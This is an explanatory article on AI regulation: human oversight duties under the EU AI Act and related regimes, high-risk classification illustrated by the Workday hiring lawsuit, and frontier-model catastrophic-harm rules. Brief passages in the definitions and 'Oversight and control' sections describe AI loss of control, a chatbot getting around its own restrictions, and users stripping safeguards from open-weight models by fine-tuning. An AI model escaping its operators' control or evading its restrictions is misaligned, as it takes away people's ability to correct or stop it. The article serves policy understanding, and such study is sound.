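# Human oversight requirements and safeguards against catastrophic harm in AI regulation

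## What are human oversight rules and catastrophic-harm rules each meant to prevent?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) protect people in two ways. Human oversight rules cover systems that affect individuals in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medicine, and they require that a competent person can understand, check, override or stop the system. Catastrophic-harm rules require developers of the most capable AI models to prevent rare events that could kill many people or do irreversible damage. Some governments place similar duties on life scientists. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. California passed a separate law on catastrophic harm, SB 53, in 2025.

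### A rejected applicant and a biological attack

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used human-resources software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. He says in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* that one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night, and he concluded that no human had read his application. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its recommendation tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other applicants join his age claim as a group. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday told the court that its software had handled 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period at issue.

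No court has decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to dissolve the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000. Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But unsuccessful applicants everywhere report rejection or silence, so only a comparison of rates would show whether the features made a difference. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

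But if such a tool ranked one qualified applicant too low, a recruiter could reopen the file, the employer could correct the tool, and a court could award damages.

Suppose a person with little training in biology gets expert-level help from an AI model, makes a pathogen and releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The experts also found it difficult to judge how much material obstacles still hold novices back. The probability of such an attack is therefore unknown, but people would die, and an appeal procedure could not reverse that.

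The law treats these cases differently partly because they differ in frequency. More than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, according to a Reuters figure in WSOC-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), so there are many decisions to check for mistakes. An employer or a regulator can have people reread a sample of rejected applications and count the errors, but nobody can sample attacks that have not happened. Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

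The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a hiring tool and a dangerous model can pose equal risk even if the harms they cause differ greatly in size. Suppose a faulty hiring tool costs 10,000 applicants $10,000 each every year, for a total of $100 million. A model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster has the same expected annual loss. The hiring tool leaves 10,000 files a year to examine and 10,000 people to compensate. With the model, there is no harm to examine until a disaster happens, and a regulator who watched it for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing none (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). If a disaster did happen, the developer might well be unable to pay for it.

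The victims are also in different positions. A rejected job applicant is an identifiable person who can ask a known employer for a second look, but only after finding out that software was involved. A Reuters report from November 2026, which appeared in French as Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, cites experts who suspect that lawsuits over these tools are few because many applicants do not know that employers use them. Victims of a biological attack have no dealings with the developer, and the person operating the model is the attacker, so a rule that puts a human in charge of each use does not protect them. The developer can act in time by testing the model before release, blocking dangerous requests and watching for misuse, and so can the authorities if they learn of the plot.

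Harms to individuals can still be serious, and some cannot be repaired. Back pay does not undo a year of unemployment, and a medical system's error can kill a patient. A biased tool used by hundreds of employers can do enormous total damage. Human oversight rules therefore aim to let people intervene before harm occurs, as well as to provide redress afterwards, but they can tolerate some errors where rules against mass casualties cannot.

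### The terms in the statutes

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines in full. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If the Act applied to Mobley's job applications, Workday would be the provider and each employer a deployer. This matters for oversight because the provider designs the means of intervention, while the deployer employs the person who has to use them. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in an area or product the Act lists.

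Catastrophic-harm rules start from the model instead of its use. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and a frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators needed to identify such models without knowing their abilities in advance, so they chose a compute threshold. Legal duties begin when the computation used to train a model exceeds this threshold, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *EU AI Act*, an online compliance guide, gives a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

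Computation is only a proxy for danger. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. They also ordered the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters ("weights"), so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The AI Act defines the recall of a system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and no one can do any of these things to every copy of published weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. Harm is irreversible when later correction,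 compensation or recall cannot undo it. A release is irreversible even while any harm from it is only possible, though release is not a harm in itself and open weights bring large benefits to researchers and to people with few resources.

Loss of control is the least settled of these terms. Here it means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, points out that even a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions has technically escaped control. The study adopts a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research, in which "deviation" is harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded"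 loss of control is severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but does not define the term.

### In the loop and on the loop

Workday's public defence relies on human oversight. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". How much that protects an applicant depends on what the recruiter does, and the usual terms for the recruiter's role, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", have no agreed meaning.

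Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test for whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. For example, a recruiter is in the loop if rejections go out only after the recruiter approves them, and on the loop if the software sends them at midnight unless the recruiter cancels them first. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these arrangements, because a recruiter who does nothing stops every rejection under the first and none under the second. They therefore object to an older, influential scale of automation that places the two on neighbouring steps, as though the second only gave the machine a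 little more authority.

Timing also affects what a person on the loop can do. Someone who monitors decisions before they take effect can still help the applicant concerned, while someone who reads the logs once a week can only improve the treatment of later applicants. A person can also set limits in advance, which is sometimes the only option. For example, a driver can't correct an automatic emergency brake as it activates, but a human can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

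On Baum and Laux's account, a good overseer outside a decision may protect people better than a passive one who takes part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the loop. A clerk who approves everything without reading it would satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux take this to mean a human on the loop who is prepared for the task and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

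Baum and Laux propose clearer language and say they are not interpreting the AI Act's own terms. Their proposal leaves some hard cases. One person often has to fill both roles, and then judges a process they are part of. Long use of a system can also reshape the overseer's judgement. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has absorbed a warning system's approach to detecting danger and so is less able to correct it independently. It is also not always clear which step counts as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and a similar argument could be made about a ranking that recruiters simply follow.

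### Oversight and control

The distinction between control and oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) explains why review suits the hiring case and fails in the biological one. Control consists of technical and operational measures, applied before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight is review after the event, or supervision at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Engineers control a car's fuel injection with fixed limits because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it. Oversight can also help with prevention, for instance when testers attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, but the testing prevents failures only if somebody then applies a control.

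The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what one counts as the system. An inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as overseeing the machines or as part of a larger process that includes inspection. Legal usage does not follow the distinction, since "human oversight" in the AI Act includes the power to stop a system, which Manheim and Homewood would class as control.

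All oversight depends on detecting the failure, and corrective review after the event also depends on being able to reverse it or at least repair most of the damage. In hiring, the main difficulty is detection. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyse age, so age bias could go unnoticed even if everyone were willing to correct it. A mass-casualty attack is easy to detect but impossible to reverse. Manheim and Homewood conclude that passive methods such as later review and incident reports cannot by themselves prevent loss of control, although they may stop it from happening again.

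Control before release is therefore especially important, but Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can control frontier systems robustly. The developer of an open-weight model generally cannot oversee other people's copies, and users can remove the built-in restrictions by training the model further. Manheim and Homewood think publication may still be quite reasonable where foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. But the developer has to make that argument before publishing, while it can still decide not to.

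### Chronology

Legislators protected individuals from automated decisions decades before they turned to catastrophic harm from AI.

- 1978: France barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred authorities and companies from using one as their only basis.
- 1995: Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of them.
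- 2016: The EU adopted the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and whose Article 22 added a right to obtain human intervention.
- 2024: The EU adopted the AI Act, which it amended in July 2026 through the regulation that Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* incorporates.
- 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, under which, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the training of advanced models.
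- 2025: California enacted SB 53, a successor built around disclosure, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes; Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into public accountability.

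## Which AI systems count as high-risk?

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, so a provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 defines two categories of high-risk systems. The first covers certain products and their safety components regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The second covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption in Article 6(3) applies.

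The most detailed reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, missing the original deadline of 2 February reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026). Consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. There was still no final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider that follows the guidelines exactly could still lose in court.

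### Products and safety components

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product (a third-party conformity assessment). Products covered by Annex I include medical devices, toys and lifts, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

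A lift manufacturer might use AI to detect people in the doorway and hold the doors open. The detector is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body has to assess the lift. If the law let the manufacturer certify the lift without outside assessment, the same detector would fall outside Article 6(1), even though a failure could injure someone just as badly. The Annex I route therefore relies on legislators' earlier judgements about which products need independent checks.

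The AI Act defines a "safety component" as, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that only this definition applies under Article 6(1), so a manufacturer cannot rely on a different one in the law on its product. The manufacturer also cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, which is available only for Annex III systems.

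### The listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the annex's exhaustive list.

Credit scoring shows how fine the distinctions can be. The list includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, but not software that assesses only companies. The European Commission's draft also leaves out the assessment of a business owner who backs a loan to their own company, because the company is the main beneficiary, though the owner may still have a lot to lose.

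An AI system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission interprets this to mean that a provider that presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything also intends the high-risk uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed tools are high-risk, which providers can rebut only by excluding high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all their documents.

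Customers can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. For example, an employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

### A human reviewer does not change the class

A tool that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk even if, as Workday argues, employers make the hiring decisions. The European Commission reasons that human involvement changes neither a system's purpose nor its area of use, so it doesn't affect whether Annex III covers the system. Human oversight is one of the requirements for systems classed as high-risk.

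One of the draft's examples is a matching tool that gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review and override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Another is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in high-volume hiring the employer may drop "high risk" applicants before the caseworker opens their files.

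By contrast, a person's involvement can exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. If the AI Act worked the same way, a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective just by promising that someone would oversee the system, and no duty would remain under which to check that promise. The drawback of the Commission's approach is that it also covers tools whose reviewers do read every file.

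Human involvement can still help a provider claim the exemption in Article 6(3) by showing that a system only prepares material for a person or only improves work that a person has finished.

### The exemption and its four conditions

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The examples come from the draft and the Act's preamble.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Ranking the documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful", goes too far.
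- The system improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed. It may flag contradictions in a finished decision, but it may not put forward a substantially different one.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, for instance inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It may not replace or influence the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
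- The system performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that an official will need. A recommendation about the particular case is no longer preparation.

The European Commission writes that a provider does not have to assess risk separately. Once a system meets one of the four conditions, the law treats it as posing no significant risk, even if some risks remain. But the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of a general requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In practice, a provider therefore needs to look beyond the wording of the conditions and consider how much its system's output could affect the human's decision.

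A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, nor is using a customs system to estimate the risk posed by a shipping container. The draft describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. This tool could satisfy the condition on detecting patterns, but it loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though they are not the job applicants.

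The rule that profiling is always high-risk applies only to systems that already fall under Annex III. A film service does not become high-risk by profiling its viewers to recommend films.

The provider makes the assessment itself. It must write down the system's purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not perform profiling. It must also enter the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. National authorities can ask for the document, re-examine the system and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

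### One hiring tool, step by step

For example, a recruitment tool might use a model trained on past hiring decisions to compare CVs with a job description and give recruiters a ranked list. The tool is an AI system under the AI Act, which defines one as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Annex I does not cover the tool, because it is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one.

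Annex III does apply, because its entry on employment names systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. According to the European Commission, the tool is covered if its output "appreciably influences the decision-making process", even if it does not make the final choice.

The tool meets none of the four conditions. Scoring applicants is more than a procedural task. No human has yet assessed the CVs, so the tool has no finished work to improve or compare with earlier decisions. Ranking applicants also means evaluating particular people, which is more than preparation. Even if the tool met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it profiles applicants, using personal data to predict how well they would do a job. This is true even if a recruiter approves every rejection. Under the current timetable, the provider and the employers using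 the tool must meet the resulting duties from 2 December 2027.

Without the ranking, the tool would only convert CVs into a common file format. If the converter follows fixed rules written by a programmer, it may not be an AI system, in which case the high-risk rules do not apply. If it uses a trained model to turn scanned CVs into text, it still processes job applications, so the provider has to consider Annex III. But the Commission accepts that converting file formats may be a preparatory task, and the profiling rule does not block the exemption because the converter does not evaluate anyone. After documenting its reasoning and registering the converter, the provider can sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

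If the provider sells the converter and the ranking model as one package, the exemption no longer applies. The Commission assesses linked components together when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. A preparatory component stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. This test is hard to apply when an employer buys the converter from one company and the ranking model from another, because the ranking depends on the converted text even though the products are separate.

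The difference between an exempt CV database and a high-risk sourcing tool is also small. The draft exempts a system that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cites the condition for preparatory tasks.) A sourcing tool is high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and it returns a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for welders with ten years' experience also gets a list of names. The distinction seems to be that the sourcing tool matches candidates to the criteria, but a good search function does some matching too.

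Exempt systems can also do harm. If the converter scrambles two-column CVs, some applicants will lose interviews, and probably nobody will tell them why.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I systems, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the new dates had not changed as of early December.

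Legislators gave two reasons: late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows an officially published one is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out for itself what counts as sufficient accuracy or effective oversight.

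In January 2026, two EU privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned in a joint opinion that the delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was developing quickly. They urged legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency. Applicants keep their rights under the GDPR and discrimination law in the meantime, but the Workday case illustrates how difficult it is to prove discrimination without information about how the software works.

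The rule on existing systems strengthens the objection. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Legal 500 notes that the cutoff date for this rule has also moved. A company could therefore launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't significantly redesign the tool. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI products change quickly, however, so the exemption may be short-lived for many of them.

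The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again, unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

### Canada's impact levels and the US "high-impact" category

Canada's federal government classifies each project by its expected effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so, as in the EU, adding an official to the process does not exempt a system from the rules. The level of impact determines what the official has to do.

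| Level | Expected impact of the decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate; likely to be reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

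Levels III and IV therefore put a human in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, and not merely on it.

A department finds its level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score is a percentage of the maximum risk points, and each level covers a quarter of the scale. If a project earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A project at 55% would start at Level III, and the deduction would bring it to about 47% (0.85 × 55), which is Level II. The department would then no longer need a human to make the final decision. The deduction can therefore let a department remove one safeguard because it has others, based on its own answers, though there is a case for rewarding good safeguards.

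The United States has a separate scheme for federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. (South Korea's AI law uses the same term for its own category.) The definition can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including screening job applicants, and an agency that disagrees about a particular system must document its reasons.

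The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact systems. Agencies must test a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators, and provide human oversight and accountability. They must also seek feedback from users and the public, and give people affected by a decision access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind private employers, so it would not have helped Mobley.

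### Lists and case-by-case assessment

Under the EU's list, the seller of the CV-ranking tool can tell before the first sale whether the tool is high-risk, and the classification is the same in every member state. Under a scheme like Canada's, officials could assign the same software different levels in different projects, depending on how they judged its effects. That variation is a problem for a company that sells one product to hundreds of customers, but it matters less to a government department assessing its own project.

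A list leaves some cases out, though, such as the business owner who backs a company loan. The Commission can add a new harmful use to Annex III, but only under conditions set in the Act and through a formal legal procedure. The Act provides for a yearly review of the list. Canada's questionnaire can cover a new kind of government decision without being amended.

OMB combines a general definition with a list of presumed uses, which should reduce gaps in coverage. But "principal basis" looks like a harder test to meet than the Commission's "appreciably influences". An agency could argue that a ranking was only one of several things its recruiters considered. The draft guidelines make that argument difficult for an EU provider.

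All three schemes let the organisation that wants to use or sell a system make the first assessment, and it usually benefits from a lower classification. In the EU, the obvious way to seek one is to describe a tool as merely preparatory. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) to avoid high-risk classification, but the draft offers them only limited relief. The profiling rule is probably the strongest obstacle in hiring, because a tool that provides any useful information about an applicant's suitability usually evaluates that person.

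Registration is the other main check. It lets regulators, customers and journalists see who has claimed an exemption, but someone still has to compare the provider's description with what the product does. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have ended the duty to register exempt systems. The two data protection bodies objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly, and the duty remained. Because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, there is little evidence yet of how often providers will claim the exemption or how often authorities will challenge them.

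## What must the human overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk CV-ranking tool to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26(2) requires an employer that uses the tool to assign suitable people to do so. The Digital Omnibus delayed both duties but did not change their wording. Job applicants in the EU already have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, but only against decisions in which no human plays a real part. The UK, California and Colorado have since written their own tests for what counts as a real part.

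### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A ranking tool that showed recruiters only its top 20 applicants would probably fail this requirement, because recruiters could not notice a good applicant ranked 21st.

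Under paragraph 2, oversight has to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer reusing applicants' scores to set their salaries. The requirement applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, for example on data quality and accuracy. Oversight doesn't replace those requirements, so a provider can't sell an inaccurate tool and leave recruiters to correct it.

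Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, for instance by holding back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as rereading one in every fifty rejected applications. The provider may use either kind or both, but it has to identify the measures before it sells the system, so an employer should not have to work out alone how to supervise the software.

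Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions (a recruiter might need to know that the tool reads two-column CVs badly);
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means "better than 80% of applicants" or "80% likely to do the job well";
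- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The safe state differs from system to system. A halted hiring tool is safe if applications wait in a queue, but not if the employer's software treats an unprocessed application as a rejection. An insulin pump that simply stops could endanger the patient. The stop button is for the people using the system, and is separate from a government's power to order a shutdown.

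Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be enabled to do these things, but it doesn't specify how often they must do them or how many errors they must catch. Whether they do catch errors is an empirical question that the Act leaves open. The requirement on automation bias is the weakest, because a recruiter can be well aware of the bias and still give in to it.

A system is also difficult to understand and interpret when its provider bought the main component from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a general-purpose model from another company reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up shortlists. The paper turns the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for providers. It concludes that the provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and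 that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. The paper analyses legal duties and information flows but does not measure recruiters at work.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, offers a partial remedy. It requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider, and authorities can fine them if they don't. This helps a provider whose supplier withholds information, but it helps less if the supplier itself can't explain why its model scored one applicant at 62 and another at 71.

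Article 14 may apply only in part, or not directly, to some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where laws on products such as medical devices already protect people equally well, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching rules into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

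### Two people for each biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check could add almost nothing if the second checker tends to agree with the first. If each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second checker sees that the first has approved the match and tends to go along with it, the figure could be close to 10%.

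The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these fields are the main users of the technology, and a false match there can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A legislator has to provide for the exception, but if a country used it fully, the rule would apply mostly to private companies and other public bodies. The rest of Article 14 would still require one person to oversee the system.

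### The deployer's staff

Article 14 would achieve little if the person overseeing a system were afraid to press the stop button. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

A recruiter might meet some of these conditions and not others. A recruiter who has never hired welders may lack the competence to see that the tool has ranked a good one too low, and one who needs a manager's signature to reopen a rejected file lacks authority. Time is presumably a form of support. A recruiter who must check 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be too little to read the CV, let alone compare it with the score. The Act sets no minimum time, and paragraph 3 of *Article 26* leaves deployers free to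 organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's measures.

The Omnibus weakened a related duty, which required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support its development, and don't have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Article 26(2) is unchanged, so an employer can't use the weaker rule to justify assigning an untrained overseer to a high-risk system.

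### Deliberate errors and a choice of loop

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, developed from a pilot with companies. It is one of the more concrete accounts of what compliance could look like. It uses two invented examples, a system that proposes welfare payments to families and an insulin pump that proposes doses.

Its most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that produces wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it to test staff before launch and during training. For example, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The welfare official must spot a payment that doesn't match a family's income and needs.

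AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The restriction is sensible for insulin, but it limits what can be learned from the test. A doctor who knows that a training session may contain planted errors will probably look harder than one approving the two-hundredth correct dose of the month. An employer could run a more realistic test of recruiters who oversee a hiring tool by adding invented applicants to the live queue, though this would take up some of the recruiters' time.

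AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did. An employer could then calculate how often recruiters depart from the ranking. If they never did so over thousands of files, that would suggest rubber-stamping, though the tool could also be very good. Only an independent review of some files would show which explanation was right.

AESIA is stricter than Baum and Laux about when a human should be in the loop rather than on the loop. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It is wary of on-the-loop oversight, which it describes as intervention after the system has acted, because the effects on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. A recruiter who has until midnight to cancel the software's rejections would count as on the loop for Baum and Laux, but fits neither of AESIA's levels.

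A human can't always validate each action. In AESIA's example, a doctor approves each dose before the patient refills the pump, but real pumps that adjust insulin every few minutes can't wait for a doctor. Those pumps need limits that the doctor sets in advance, alarms, and a way to stop the pump safely. Whichever level the deployer chooses, AESIA requires a means of immediate deactivation and a plan for continuing the work without the system.

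The guide ends with a list of 32 documents and manuals. The provider's documents include instructions for using the forced-error mode and for interrupting the system, while the deployer must record the level of autonomy it chose and the corresponding procedure. A regulator can check these documents quickly, but even when they are all complete, overseers may still approve everything.

### The missing oversight standard

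There is no official standard for oversight yet. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. But *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote the standard, ties it to Article 17, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 14.

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. When AESIA wrote its guide in December 2025, the standards bodies planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together in Part 1. By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging, according to the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and oversight had moved to Part 3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists 7 October as the end of the public consultation.

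Judging by its table of contents, the draft is more specific than Article 14, with separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. It also covers testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric identification, it has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches.

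DIN also lists three categories of measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. If the final standard keeps retrospective review, some providers may be able to rely on it, though AESIA hesitates to recommend it for high-risk systems. In hiring, its usefulness would depend largely on how soon the review took place and whether the job was still open.

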